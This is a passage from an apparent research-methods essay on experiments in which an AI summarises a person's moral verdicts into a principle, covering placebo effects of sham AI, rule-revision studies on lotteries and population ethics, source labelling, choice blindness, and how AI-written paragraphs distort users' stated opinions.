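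Experimenters can also test whether the principle is specific to the participant by showing Ana her own principle among three strangers' principles and asking her to pick hers. Someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Dickson and Kelly describe a similar test with personality profiles, in which senior and graduate students reliably picked their real profile over its reverse. Younger students did so in only one of two experiments, perhaps because the other was too small to detect a modest ability. This test has to come at the end of the study, because participants who have seen several principles may work out the design.

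### When people expect the AI to help

Participants who believe an AI has analysed their values may try harder, or feel clearer about their views, because they expect to benefit. In medicine this is called a placebo effect. Researchers in human-computer interaction have looked for it using sham AI, a system that does nothing but that participants believe is helping them.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to their stress, but no AI was involved. In their second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with it, but they solved 61 percent of the puzzles in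 each set.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a tiny improvement. Participants had to recognise letters that flashed on a screen. When they believed that an AI was adjusting the pace, they were right 90.07 percent of the time, compared with 89.35 percent otherwise, and answered 7 milliseconds faster. Practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The researchers told some participants that the AI made people perform worse and feel more stressed, but on average even these participants expected it to help.

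Later work has not produced larger effects. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving it in two of the three rounds. The students rated their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7 with the supposed AI and 3.6 without it. Their speed, accuracy and usability ratings did not differ significantly. In interviews, though, some described the mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected deception. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

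Sham AI reliably raises people's expectations and sometimes their self-reports afterwards, but it has had little or no effect on measured performance. This is only partly reassuring about the feedback loop, because a verdict on the dinner guest depends on the person giving it and is easier to adjust than performance on a word puzzle, which has a correct answer. If Ana thinks the AI is supposed to make her more consistent, she can become more consistent by paying closer attention or by repeating answers she remembers.

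An active control, meaning a comparison group that receives a similar activity, does not necessarily solve this problem. Boot and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argue that researchers can credit an improvement to the treatment only if the control group expects to improve as much as the treated group does. Their main example is research on video games as mental training, which compared fast action games with slower games such as Tetris. According to the University of Illinois, the researchers showed people short videos of the games and asked which mental tests each game would help with. People expected larger benefits from the action game on exactly the tests where the training studies had found them. Those studies therefore could not rule out expectations as the cause of the improvements, though this does not prove that expectations caused them.

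Researchers were slow to take the advice. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of computer training for older adults published between 2016 and 2018. Nine had an active control group, and only four measured expectations. None used the most exact kind of active control, which is identical to the treatment except for the ingredient that is supposed to work. A yoked principle comes close to that standard, because the procedure and the texts are the same and only the personal fit differs.

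Even so, Ben may read Ana's rule, decide that the AI has misunderstood him, and stop trying. Experimenters can detect this by asking participants how much they expect the exercise to help, once before they read a principle and once after. Random assignment should make the first answers similar across groups, so if the second answers differ between groups, the principles changed what people expected. Because the question may suggest that improvement is the goal, experimenters could instead follow Boot and colleagues and ask separate people who only look at the materials.

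It would be a mistake to statistically remove the later difference in expectations. If Ana becomes more hopeful because the principle fits her, her extra effort is part of how a fitting principle works. It would be better to include a generic principle as well as a mismatched one. The generic principle can make readers feel understood, so it should raise their expectations about as much as their own principle would, while the mismatched one is closer in content to their own. If people shown their own principle did better than both other groups, expectations alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

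Recruitment also affects participants' expectations. Masurovsky describes a study in which one advertisement offered "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" and another invited people to take part in a study. Those who answered the first improved more on the tests given after training, although the two groups did equally well on the training itself. An invitation to "discover your moral principles with AI" would probably attract people who already believe it works. An invitation to answer questions about everyday situations would avoid that.

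### A fitting principle can still lean towards the model

Suppose 200 people gave the same ten verdicts as Ana, and half of them would excuse the daughter who lies to her nearly blind father about his car. The harm rule and the agreement rule fit all 200 equally well, but the model is biased towards harm-based rules and writes the harm rule for everyone. Experimenters show this rule to 100 people and Ben's rule to the other 100. Afterwards, 70 people in the first group and 45 in the second excuse the daughter. People who read their own principle apply it more consistently to a new case, so the difference of 25 people looks like the benefit of a principle that fits.

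If the model had leaned towards the agreement rule, perhaps only 30 people in the first group would have excused the daughter. Their principle would have fitted their original verdicts just as well, and their coherence could have risen just as much, but their verdicts would have moved in the opposite direction. Subtracting the mismatched group's results cannot remove a leaning in how the model summarises verdicts like Ana's, because that leaning affects people only through principles that fit them.

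## When a principle and a choice conflict, which one people give up

A model's leaning towards harm-based rules mostly affects people who change their verdicts to fit a rule, because they end up with whatever view the model wrote down. People who drop the rule instead are hardly affected. Experimenters therefore need to know whether people usually give up the rule or the verdict when the two conflict.

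The closest completed experiments come from economics. Participants say which general rules they want their choices to follow, make choices that break some of these rules, and then decide what to revise. The choices are about money and the researchers supply the rules, but the steps are otherwise nearly the same as in the feedback loop.

### Accepting a rule, breaking it and reconsidering

Economists' standard theory of rational choice rests on a few rules, called axioms, such as transitivity. People often break these rules, and economists have long disagreed about whether they do so by mistake or because they don't accept the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let participants answer for themselves. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would change her choices to follow the rule once she understood it and saw what those choices implied.

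The researchers recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, for sessions of about an hour. Participants began by choosing rules for picking between lotteries, meaning sets of money prizes with stated chances. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and participants knew only that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have the researchers apply it for them or to make their own choices. For instance, if someone accepted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C, the researchers picked A over C for her. Each person's payment depended on one randomly drawn decision from the whole experiment, so accepting a bad rule could cost money.

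Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted the lotteries from earlier experiments where people often broke the rules, and list them in an online appendix. Two of the problems show how different the violations can be.

In one problem, a participant chooses between a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. She might take the $10 lottery, then take the $6 one when she later sees only those two. Removing the $7 lottery would then have changed her choice, even though it was plainly worse than the $10 one. This breaks the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or the unwanted-option rule for short, which says that taking away an option she didn't pick should not change her choice.

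In one problem, a participant chooses between $10 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $13.50. In another, she chooses between a 25 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $13.50, so each chance is a quarter of what it was. According to the independence axiom, someone who takes the certain $10 should also take the 25 percent chance of $10, but many people switch to the 20 percent chance of $13.50.

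Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. The researchers explained in neutral wording that the rule would have led to a different choice. Participants could change a lottery choice, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. Changing nothing took no effort, but neither way of removing the conflict was the default. Participants faced six conflicts on average and as many as 22.

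Participants accepted the six axioms about 85 percent of the time. They broke axioms they had accepted on 30 percent of occasions and axioms they had not accepted on 24 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they saw that a lottery choice conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they changed the choice in 47 percent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

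People changed their choices much more often in the first problem than in the second. Eighteen people accepted the unwanted-option rule and then broke it in the problem above. Fifteen of them changed a lottery choice, and nobody gave up the rule. In the problem with the certain $10, 37 people accepted the independence axiom and broke it. Eleven changed a lottery choice, four gave up the axiom, and 21 left both as they were. It is hard to think of a reason to let a useless option sway a choice, but a person may well value certainty for its own sake. Ana's slips differ from her real exceptions in the same way, and a single average over all conflicts hides that difference.

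### Opposite rules

Participants might accept rules just because researchers offered them, and might change their choices because a screen that points out a conflict looks like criticism. To measure these demand effects, Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C gets C instead of A. The control axioms looked the same as the real ones and carried the same payments, so people who accept rules out of politeness, laziness or confusion should accept these too.

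The researchers also included six meaningless distractor rules about unrelated lotteries. Under one of them, a participant who picked P over Q would get R instead of S, which amounts to a random choice. Adding these rules and presenting all 18 in random order made participants less likely to notice that the others came in opposing pairs.

Participants accepted the opposite rules only 11 percent of the time, and about two-thirds never accepted one. So politeness and laziness can explain only a small part of the 85 percent. The few who accepted an opposite rule also went through the revision stage when their choices broke it, which gives a baseline for the revisions.

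| What people did about the conflict | Real rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a lottery choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% |

In a fifth of these conflicts, people changed their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense. Some of the 47 percent presumably reflects the same willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen. The two figures differ by 27 points, but people who accept absurd rules may be unusually careless, so the figures come partly from different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite. These people changed their lottery choices in 40 percent of conflicts with the real rule and 19 percent of conflicts with its opposite.

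An online follow-up with 500 people tested only the independence axiom and gave a weaker result. Three-quarters accepted the axiom and one-quarter accepted its opposite. When people's lottery choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, whether that rule was the axiom or its opposite.

The researchers also gave these participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored below average changed their lottery choices in 36 percent of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17 percent. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. Those who changed their lottery choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, and that a fast answer can mean a strong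 preference. But the people who changed their choices to fit the axiom may also have been those who had examined it least, which would count as deference in the feedback loop.

One result suggests that people did want to revise their choices. Before the revision stage, participants could say whether they would rather have their revised choices count or receive an extra dollar. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in the appendix that 46 percent preferred to revise for at least one axiom. Few people would give up a dollar just to please a researcher.

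### How many of the rules the result holds for

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis treated every conflict as independent, so someone with ten conflicts counted ten times, and rules with more lottery problems counted for more. Bayle and colleagues gave each person equal weight and examined the six rules separately. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit a real rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the unwanted-option rule.

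For some of the other rules, there was too little data to show a difference. One axiom requires people to choose the same way when they face the same choice twice. People changed their choices in 79 percent of conflicts with this axiom and 43 percent of conflicts with its opposite, but there were only seven of the latter. The evidence against a general effect is stronger for stochastic dominance, which requires people to take a lottery if, for any amount, it gives them a better chance of winning at least that much. People changed their choices less often in conflicts with this rule (29 percent) than in conflicts with its opposite (44 percent), although there were only 16 of the latter.

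Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people in the United States, using only the unwanted-option rule. On average, participants changed their choices in 21 percent of their conflicts with the real rule and 7 percent of their conflicts with its opposite. By the same measure, the laboratory figures were 71 and 17 percent. The standardised difference was 0.50, compared with 1.30 in the laboratory.

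Seventy-eight percent of the online participants accepted the real rule, but 51 percent accepted its opposite, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Online participants may read quickly and accept whatever they see. Researchers who run the feedback loop online should expect something similar, and they would not notice it without testing an opposite principle.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity might explain why the rules differ. Three of the axioms involve mixing lotteries together, and people may fail to see that they have broken such a rule even when someone points it out. If so, a person who leaves a conflict unresolved may reject the rule, or she may never have understood it. Before showing Ana any conflicts, experimenters could ask her to apply the principle to a new case. If she can't, her later decision to keep or drop it is weak evidence of whether she accepts it.

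### Reasons to break a rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the nonsensical opposite rules could have made the real axioms look better than they would have looked alone. Another criticism, from Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, is that a simple rule is attractive in the abstract, and nothing in the experiment reminded participants why they might want to break it. The opposite rules don't provide that reminder, since nobody would reject transitivity to adopt its reverse.

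Older experiments did present the other side. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people make choices in problems that test the independence axiom, then showed them arguments for and against those choices. Few people changed their minds. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, these participants found the argument against the axiom more convincing, even in a problem where most of them chose as the axiom requires. The original study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated it in 2024 with a much larger sample. Bayle and colleagues report that people still broke the axiom after reading the arguments in its favour.

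Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck to give reasons for breaking a rule a fairer chance. They kept four of the axioms and dropped the opposites and distractors. They called the rules "choice assistants" and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might miss. In this problem, the computer draws one column at random:

| Chance of the column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
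|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at least €9, and lottery 2 only 58 percent. Lottery 1 therefore stochastically dominates lottery 2. But if the last column comes up, someone who took lottery 1 gets nothing and knows she could have won €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take lottery 2.

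The main experiment, in Bonn, had 237 participants. Acceptance of the four axioms ranged from 40 to 83 percent, compared with 82 to 90 percent in the original study. In the revision stage, participants reviewed all their choices that bore on a rule, including those that already fitted it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. The layout doesn't seem to explain this, because intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes among another 112 people who saw the original, plainer layout.

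The result depends on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who accepted a rule and then broke it. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had initially rejected a rule, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity.

Both ways of counting seem biased. Excluding people who reject a rule removes those most likely to stand by their choices. Including them can make inertia look like conviction, because someone who rejects a rule at the start, breaks it and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. People count as having made a mistake only if they change something. In about 70 percent of the intentional cases, people gave the same answer about the rule at the start and the end.

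The drop in acceptance is also hard to interpret because Herweg and colleagues changed the wording, the set of rules, the explanations and the country at once. To learn whether absurd opposites make people more likely to accept the real rules, researchers would have to show the opposites to a random half of participants and keep everything else the same.

### Revising without reading a rule

Benjamin and colleagues stated no rules. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several forms. One form might show two uncertain events in succession, and another their combined odds. If a student's answers differed between forms, the researchers showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify this or whether the answers should be the same. Students who wanted the same answer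 could pick either one. They could also change their minds and keep both answers, or swap both.

Many of the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent. Including these placebo pairs keeps people from taking the question as a sign that something is wrong, and shows how often they change answers just because they are prompted. Nielsen and Rehbeck had left them out for fear of tiring people. Among the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, Benjamin and colleagues found that people made 46 percent of their inconsistent pairs consistent but changed only 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs.

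Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. But some students chose differently depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment, and they did this about as often at the end (14.2 percent) as at the beginning (13.9 percent). Because students kept these inconsistencies while removing others, they were probably not revising their choices just to satisfy the researchers.

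Students' revised choices in the two sessions also agreed more often than their initial choices, 72.2 percent of the time compared with 68.1 percent. If students had only wanted to remove contradictions, they could have settled on a different set of consistent answers each time. The increase is small, though, and most of the disagreement remained.

The students' own explanations are harder to interpret. In 45.7 percent of revisions, they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both as signs that the students endorsed the rule behind the revision. The difference matters for the feedback loop, because a corrected mistake suggests that Ana has returned to a view she already held, while a change in what she wants could come from reflection or from influence. Students attributed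 only about 1 percent of revisions to choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit to such pressure.

The researchers later found a source of pressure in their own wording. They had told students that their answers to the two questions were one option "but" then another, which hints at an error. They recommend "and" instead. They had also given matching options the same letters in both forms, which may have suggested that the answers should match. Some pressure is probably unavoidable because, as Slovic and Tversky pointed out, the better an experimenter explains a rule, the more she seems to recommend it. A model that writes Ana's principle as a clear sentence and lists the verdicts that break it may therefore seem to recommend the principle.

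### Moral principles and moral cases

Money lotteries may be a poor guide to moral judgments, since few people have firm convictions about a 20 percent chance of $10. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, ran a similar experiment on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. They recruited 600 people online, and the later version of their study, *Concrete Over Abstract*, analyses 543. Participants said which general principles they accepted and judged specific cases. When a judgment conflicted with a principle, they could withdraw the principle, revise the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved.

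People were significantly more likely to withdraw a principle than to revise a judgment about a case. Nielsen and Rehbeck found the reverse with lotteries, where people who removed a conflict with a real rule changed the particular choice 79 percent of the time. Fewer people accepted the two utilitarian principles, which evaluate outcomes by people's welfare, if they had judged the cases first.

One explanation is that people give up whichever commitment they hold less firmly, as Goodman's account of reflective equilibrium suggests they should. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lottery problems that were likely to produce rule violations, and some of these offered two options of nearly equal appeal. One participant said that the choices that broke the rules had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to follow the rules. In population ethics, by contrast, a principle that sounds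 harmless may imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, happy one. People can feel strongly about that case even if they have never thought about the principle.

If this is right, people's confidence ratings from before the loop should predict which verdicts they give up, and it is useful to measure whether they revise the verdict or the principle. Changing a doubtful verdict fits ordinary reflection. But if people often give up verdicts they were nearly certain of, and do so more readily for a model's principle than for one they wrote themselves, the model probably influenced them beyond the content of the principle.

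### A revision screen for the feedback loop

When the model shows Ana that her verdict on the surgeon conflicts with the harm rule, changing the verdict, changing the rule and leaving both alone should take similar effort. If she can reverse the verdict with one click but has to type a new sentence to amend the rule, tired participants will reverse verdicts, and their views will drift towards whatever the model wrote. A button that exempts the case from the rule would make the two changes about equally easy, and Ana could put the exception into words later.

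Leaving out the option to do nothing would also distort the results. In the laboratory experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed a choice in 47 of every 100 conflicts with real rules and left 37 unresolved. If they had been forced to resolve those 37 and had done so in the same proportions as the others, about 29 more conflicts would have ended with a changed choice, for a total of 76. Nearly every participant would then have looked coherent.

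People leave conflicts unresolved for different reasons, including fatigue. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. Experimenters should therefore keep the number of conflicts small, randomise their order and ask people who change nothing whether they see a real exception, are undecided or just want to move on. They can also mix in verdicts that already fit the principle, as Benjamin and colleagues did, to measure how often people change a verdict when there is no conflict.

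The choice of a false principle for comparison matters just as much. The exact opposite of the harm rule is "a lie is wrong only if it prevents serious harm", which matches just two of Ana's ten verdicts, on the dinner guest and the surgeon. Almost nobody who read it properly would accept it, so it can identify participants who aren't paying attention, but it can't show whether attentive people give way to any rule that sounds respectable. "Every lie is wrong" would be a better test, because some philosophers have defended it and it still conflicts with four of Ana's verdicts. A mismatched principle from another participant can also work.

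Suppose people change their verdict in 50% of conflicts with their own induced principle, 40% of conflicts with a respectable principle that does not describe them, and 20% of conflicts with an absurd opposite of their own. Their own principle then has a 30-point advantage over the absurd one but only a 10-point advantage over the respectable one. The other 20 points come from people's readiness to defer to a reasonable-sounding rule, and researchers who used only absurd controls would wrongly attribute them to self-knowledge.

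Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people whether they accepted each rule before showing them any conflict with it. In the feedback loop, the model usually presents the principle and the conflicts together, so Ana may accept the principle only because the model seems to have shown that she was inconsistent. Experimenters could first show her the principle without the conflicts, alongside a plausible rival and an opposite, and ask which of them she would want to follow. Payment is harder to arrange than with lotteries, because no prize depends on whether the dinner guest did wrong. But in a study about fairness, the principle a person accepts could decide how the researchers divide real money between two strangers, which would give them a reason to read it carefully. People who reject their own principle should still go through the revision stage, so that the results cover everyone.

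## Hiding or changing the stated source of a principle

Ana's screen might show the heading "Your principle, written by AI" above the harm rule. She would learn from it that an AI wrote the rule and that the rule summarises her own judgments. Either fact could affect her response, as could the rule itself. She may trust the rule because she thinks a machine has analysed all her answers, or accept it because she doesn't want to disown what looks like her own opinion.

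Source blinding means hiding one or both of these facts from participants. A blinded heading could read "A principle about lying". Blinding removes the effect of a label, but to measure that effect, experimenters have to show the same principle under different labels, some of them false.

### Crossing the true origin with the stated one

Suppose 400 people judge Ana's ten lies. Half of them then read the principle induced from their own judgments, and half read a mismatched one. Within each half, 100 people read that the principle summarises their own judgments, and 100 read that it summarises another participant's. The experimenters record how often people change a verdict that conflicts with the principle. These results are invented:

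| True origin of the principle | Stated origin: "your judgments" | Stated origin: "another participant's judgments" |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's judgments | 50% | 40% |
| Another participant's judgments | 35% | 20% |

People who read their own principle, correctly labeled, are in the ordinary feedback loop. If it is labeled as a stranger's, their responses show how persuasive its content is when they don't think they are committed to it. People who read a stranger's principle labeled as their own show how far they will follow a false description of themselves. People who read a stranger's principle, correctly labeled, show the effect of reading any principle at all.

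| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Own minus stranger's, both labelled "your judgments" | 15 points | the effect of personal fit when readers think the principle is theirs |
| Own minus stranger's, both labelled "another participant's" | 20 points | the effect of personal fit when readers think it is not theirs |
| "Your" minus "another's", for people's own principles | 10 points | what the word "your" adds to a principle that fits |
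| "Your" minus "another's", for strangers' principles | 15 points | what the word "your" adds to a principle that may not fit |

An experiment that used only true labels would show a 30-point advantage for personal principles, 50 percent compared with 20 percent. But calling a stranger's principle "your" principle raises its figure from 20 to 35 percent, so the label could account for half of that advantage.

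In this example, the label also adds 5 points more to a stranger's principle than to the reader's own, perhaps because people who can see that a rule fits them don't need to be told. Detecting this difference between two differences as reliably as a 15-point difference between two groups would take about 18 times as many people in each group.

Experimenters can vary the true and stated author separately in the same way. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with literary style. They took 30 versions of one anecdote by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each in a different style, and had GPT-4 retell it in the same styles. Then 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without author labels, 47.8 percent with true labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped,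 so the labels moved choices by about seven points in each direction.

Thirteen language models given the same choices were much more sensitive to the labels. They chose GPT-4's passage 29.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 percent when they were swapped. Experimenters who use a language model to rate principles, for instance on how flattering they sound, should therefore hide the source from the model too.

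When a study has more than two sources, experimenters can rotate the false labels. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants read financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. Some saw correct labels, some saw none and some saw wrong ones. The wrong labels changed between tasks, so each style appeared under both of its incorrect labels. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of one odd pairing of style and label for a general effect of mislabelling.

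Crossing all four factors requires many participants. Two true authors, three stated authors (an AI, a person or nobody named), two true origins and two stated origins make 24 groups, so a study of 600 people would have only 25 in each. If the extracting model writes every principle, there are 12 groups of 50. This smaller design can still show whether naming an AI as the author changes people's responses, but not whether they respond differently to principles that a person wrote.

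### Defending views one never stated

People can end up defending the opposite of their opinion when it is presented to them as their own. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with a technique from stage magic. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated topical issues, such as whether governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email.

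The survey was on a clipboard, and the statements people rated were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. The slip covered a second set of statements, two of which had the opposite meaning. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the second set. Their ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments ought to forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that they ought to permit it. The experimenter asked each person to read three statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and to explain the ratings. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each rating in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?"

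People corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only in the debriefing that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of what people had said. By their unanimous judgment, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

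Weak opinions only partly explain why people miss reversals. An undetected reversal moved a person's apparent opinion by 4.4 points on average, about half the scale. People were more likely to correct reversals of statements they had rated near the ends of the scale, but even at the very ends they missed 31 percent. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. So it makes more sense to ask Ana how sure she is of each verdict than how strong her moral views are in general.

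The experiment shows that people will argue for a view presented as their own. It did not measure how much this attribution contributed, because no participants were asked to explain the reversed statements as another person's opinion. Some participants might have found reasons for permitting surveillance even if the view had been attributed to someone else.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in choices between texts written by AI. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one. After four of the choices, a new page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. People did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps (95 percent confidence interval 86 to 94 percent), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant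 had chosen an accurate answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly identified Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

These participants had little reason to care which response they had picked, and they could no longer see the two side by side. Forty percent also showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

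Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people often notice that their choice has been switched even when they don't mention it. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and a computer swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one eight times. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84 percent of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, even ones they had not commented on. Nine of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

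The memory test is weaker evidence than it seems because participants already knew about the swaps when they took it. They may have worked out which pictures they had originally chosen instead of remembering that they had noticed a switch. The pupil measurements don't have this problem. Hall and colleagues gave no memory test, but they asked people afterwards, with increasingly strong hints, whether anything had seemed wrong. Embarrassment or politeness could still explain some of the acceptances they counted.

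In the feedback loop, people may find a false label even harder to detect. Ana remembers at least some of her verdicts, but she has never stated a principle about lying, so she can't tell from memory that "your principle" is not hers. She can only check it against her verdicts. The list of conflicts on the screen helps her do that, and a principle that contradicts five of her verdicts should make her suspicious. At the end of the session, experimenters should ask everyone how likely they think it is that the principle came from their own answers. If they ask in writing, nobody has to accuse the experimenter of lying to their face.

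### Knowing or guessing that an AI wrote it

Landes and colleagues randomly varied the supposed author of moral advice and detected no effect on people's answers. Researchers do find a difference when they ask readers to guess the author.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 for *A moral Turing test*, a paper with a co-author at the AI company Google DeepMind. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as when to buy a computer, and others were dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Then 230 other people each read roughly 46 answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and stated whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification.

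Readers guessed the author correctly 64 percent of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71 percent for the newer model's. They agreed more with the answers humans had actually written on scenarios without moral content, and more with the AI's actual answers on dilemmas like the bridge. But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they guessed were the AI's than with those they guessed were human (standardised differences of 0.31 to 0.67).

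Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But readers guessed the source themselves, so disliking a justification could have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it. The paper's analysis of word choice suggests a third possibility. Words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in cost-benefit reasoning, predicted disagreement, and readers also took them as a sign of AI. A reader who dislikes cost-benefit reasoning could therefore reject an answer and attribute it to an AI without either reaction causing the other. Only random labels, like those Haverals and Martin used, can separate these explanations. The study also used old models, and its data are from early 2024.

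Asking about authorship may change how people read a principle. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated moral evaluations before they knew that a computer had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human-written ones on almost every dimension, and agreed more with GPT-4's. When the researchers then asked who had written each evaluation, participants did better than chance. Experimenters who want blind ratings of principles should also collect them before mentioning AI.

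These results also help estimate how much of a label's effect can remain after blinding. Suppose that readers who see no label guess correctly 70 percent of the time, for both AI and human texts. They will attribute 70 percent of the AI texts and 30 percent of the human texts to an AI, a gap of 40 points, compared with 100 points when everyone sees and believes true labels. If a guess affects readers as much as a label does, hiding the author removes only 60 percent of the label's effect. When Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite some answers to be shorter and include occasional typing errors, accuracy on the most personal dilemmas fell below 60 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, the gap would be 20 points, and blinding would remove 80 percent of the effect. The effect that remains is probably smaller than these estimates, because many readers won't think about the author unless someone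 asks.

Recognisable AI prose matters less when experimenters compare people's own principles with strangers', because the same model writes both. A bigger problem is that people may recognise their own views. If the screen attributes Ana's principle to someone else, she may notice that it fits eight of her verdicts and suspect that it is hers. The label then has less effect on her, so the experiment underestimates how much the word "your" matters. Leaving out participants who realised the label was false would make things worse, because they would mostly be people whose principles fitted them well. Experimenters would do better to keep everyone and report whose principle each participant thought it was.

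*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that how much people edited a text depended on who they believed had written it. If Ana is more willing to rewrite a rule when she thinks an AI wrote it, she may keep her verdicts and change the rule. If she thought a philosopher had written the same rule, she might instead keep it and change her verdicts.

Even complete blinding would not undo the model's choice of a rule about harm over one about agreement.

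### Approving an AI's version of one's own opinion

People often prefer an AI's account of their opinion to their own. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults in the UK to rate their agreement with three political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. One of three AI models then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time. In 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63 percent), they preferred the AI's paragraph for communicating their opinion. In 52 percent of those cases, they said it reflected their view better than their own paragraph did.

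Other readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI, thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and were more confident (by 7.8). Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, warnings that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often people edited or preferred the paragraphs.

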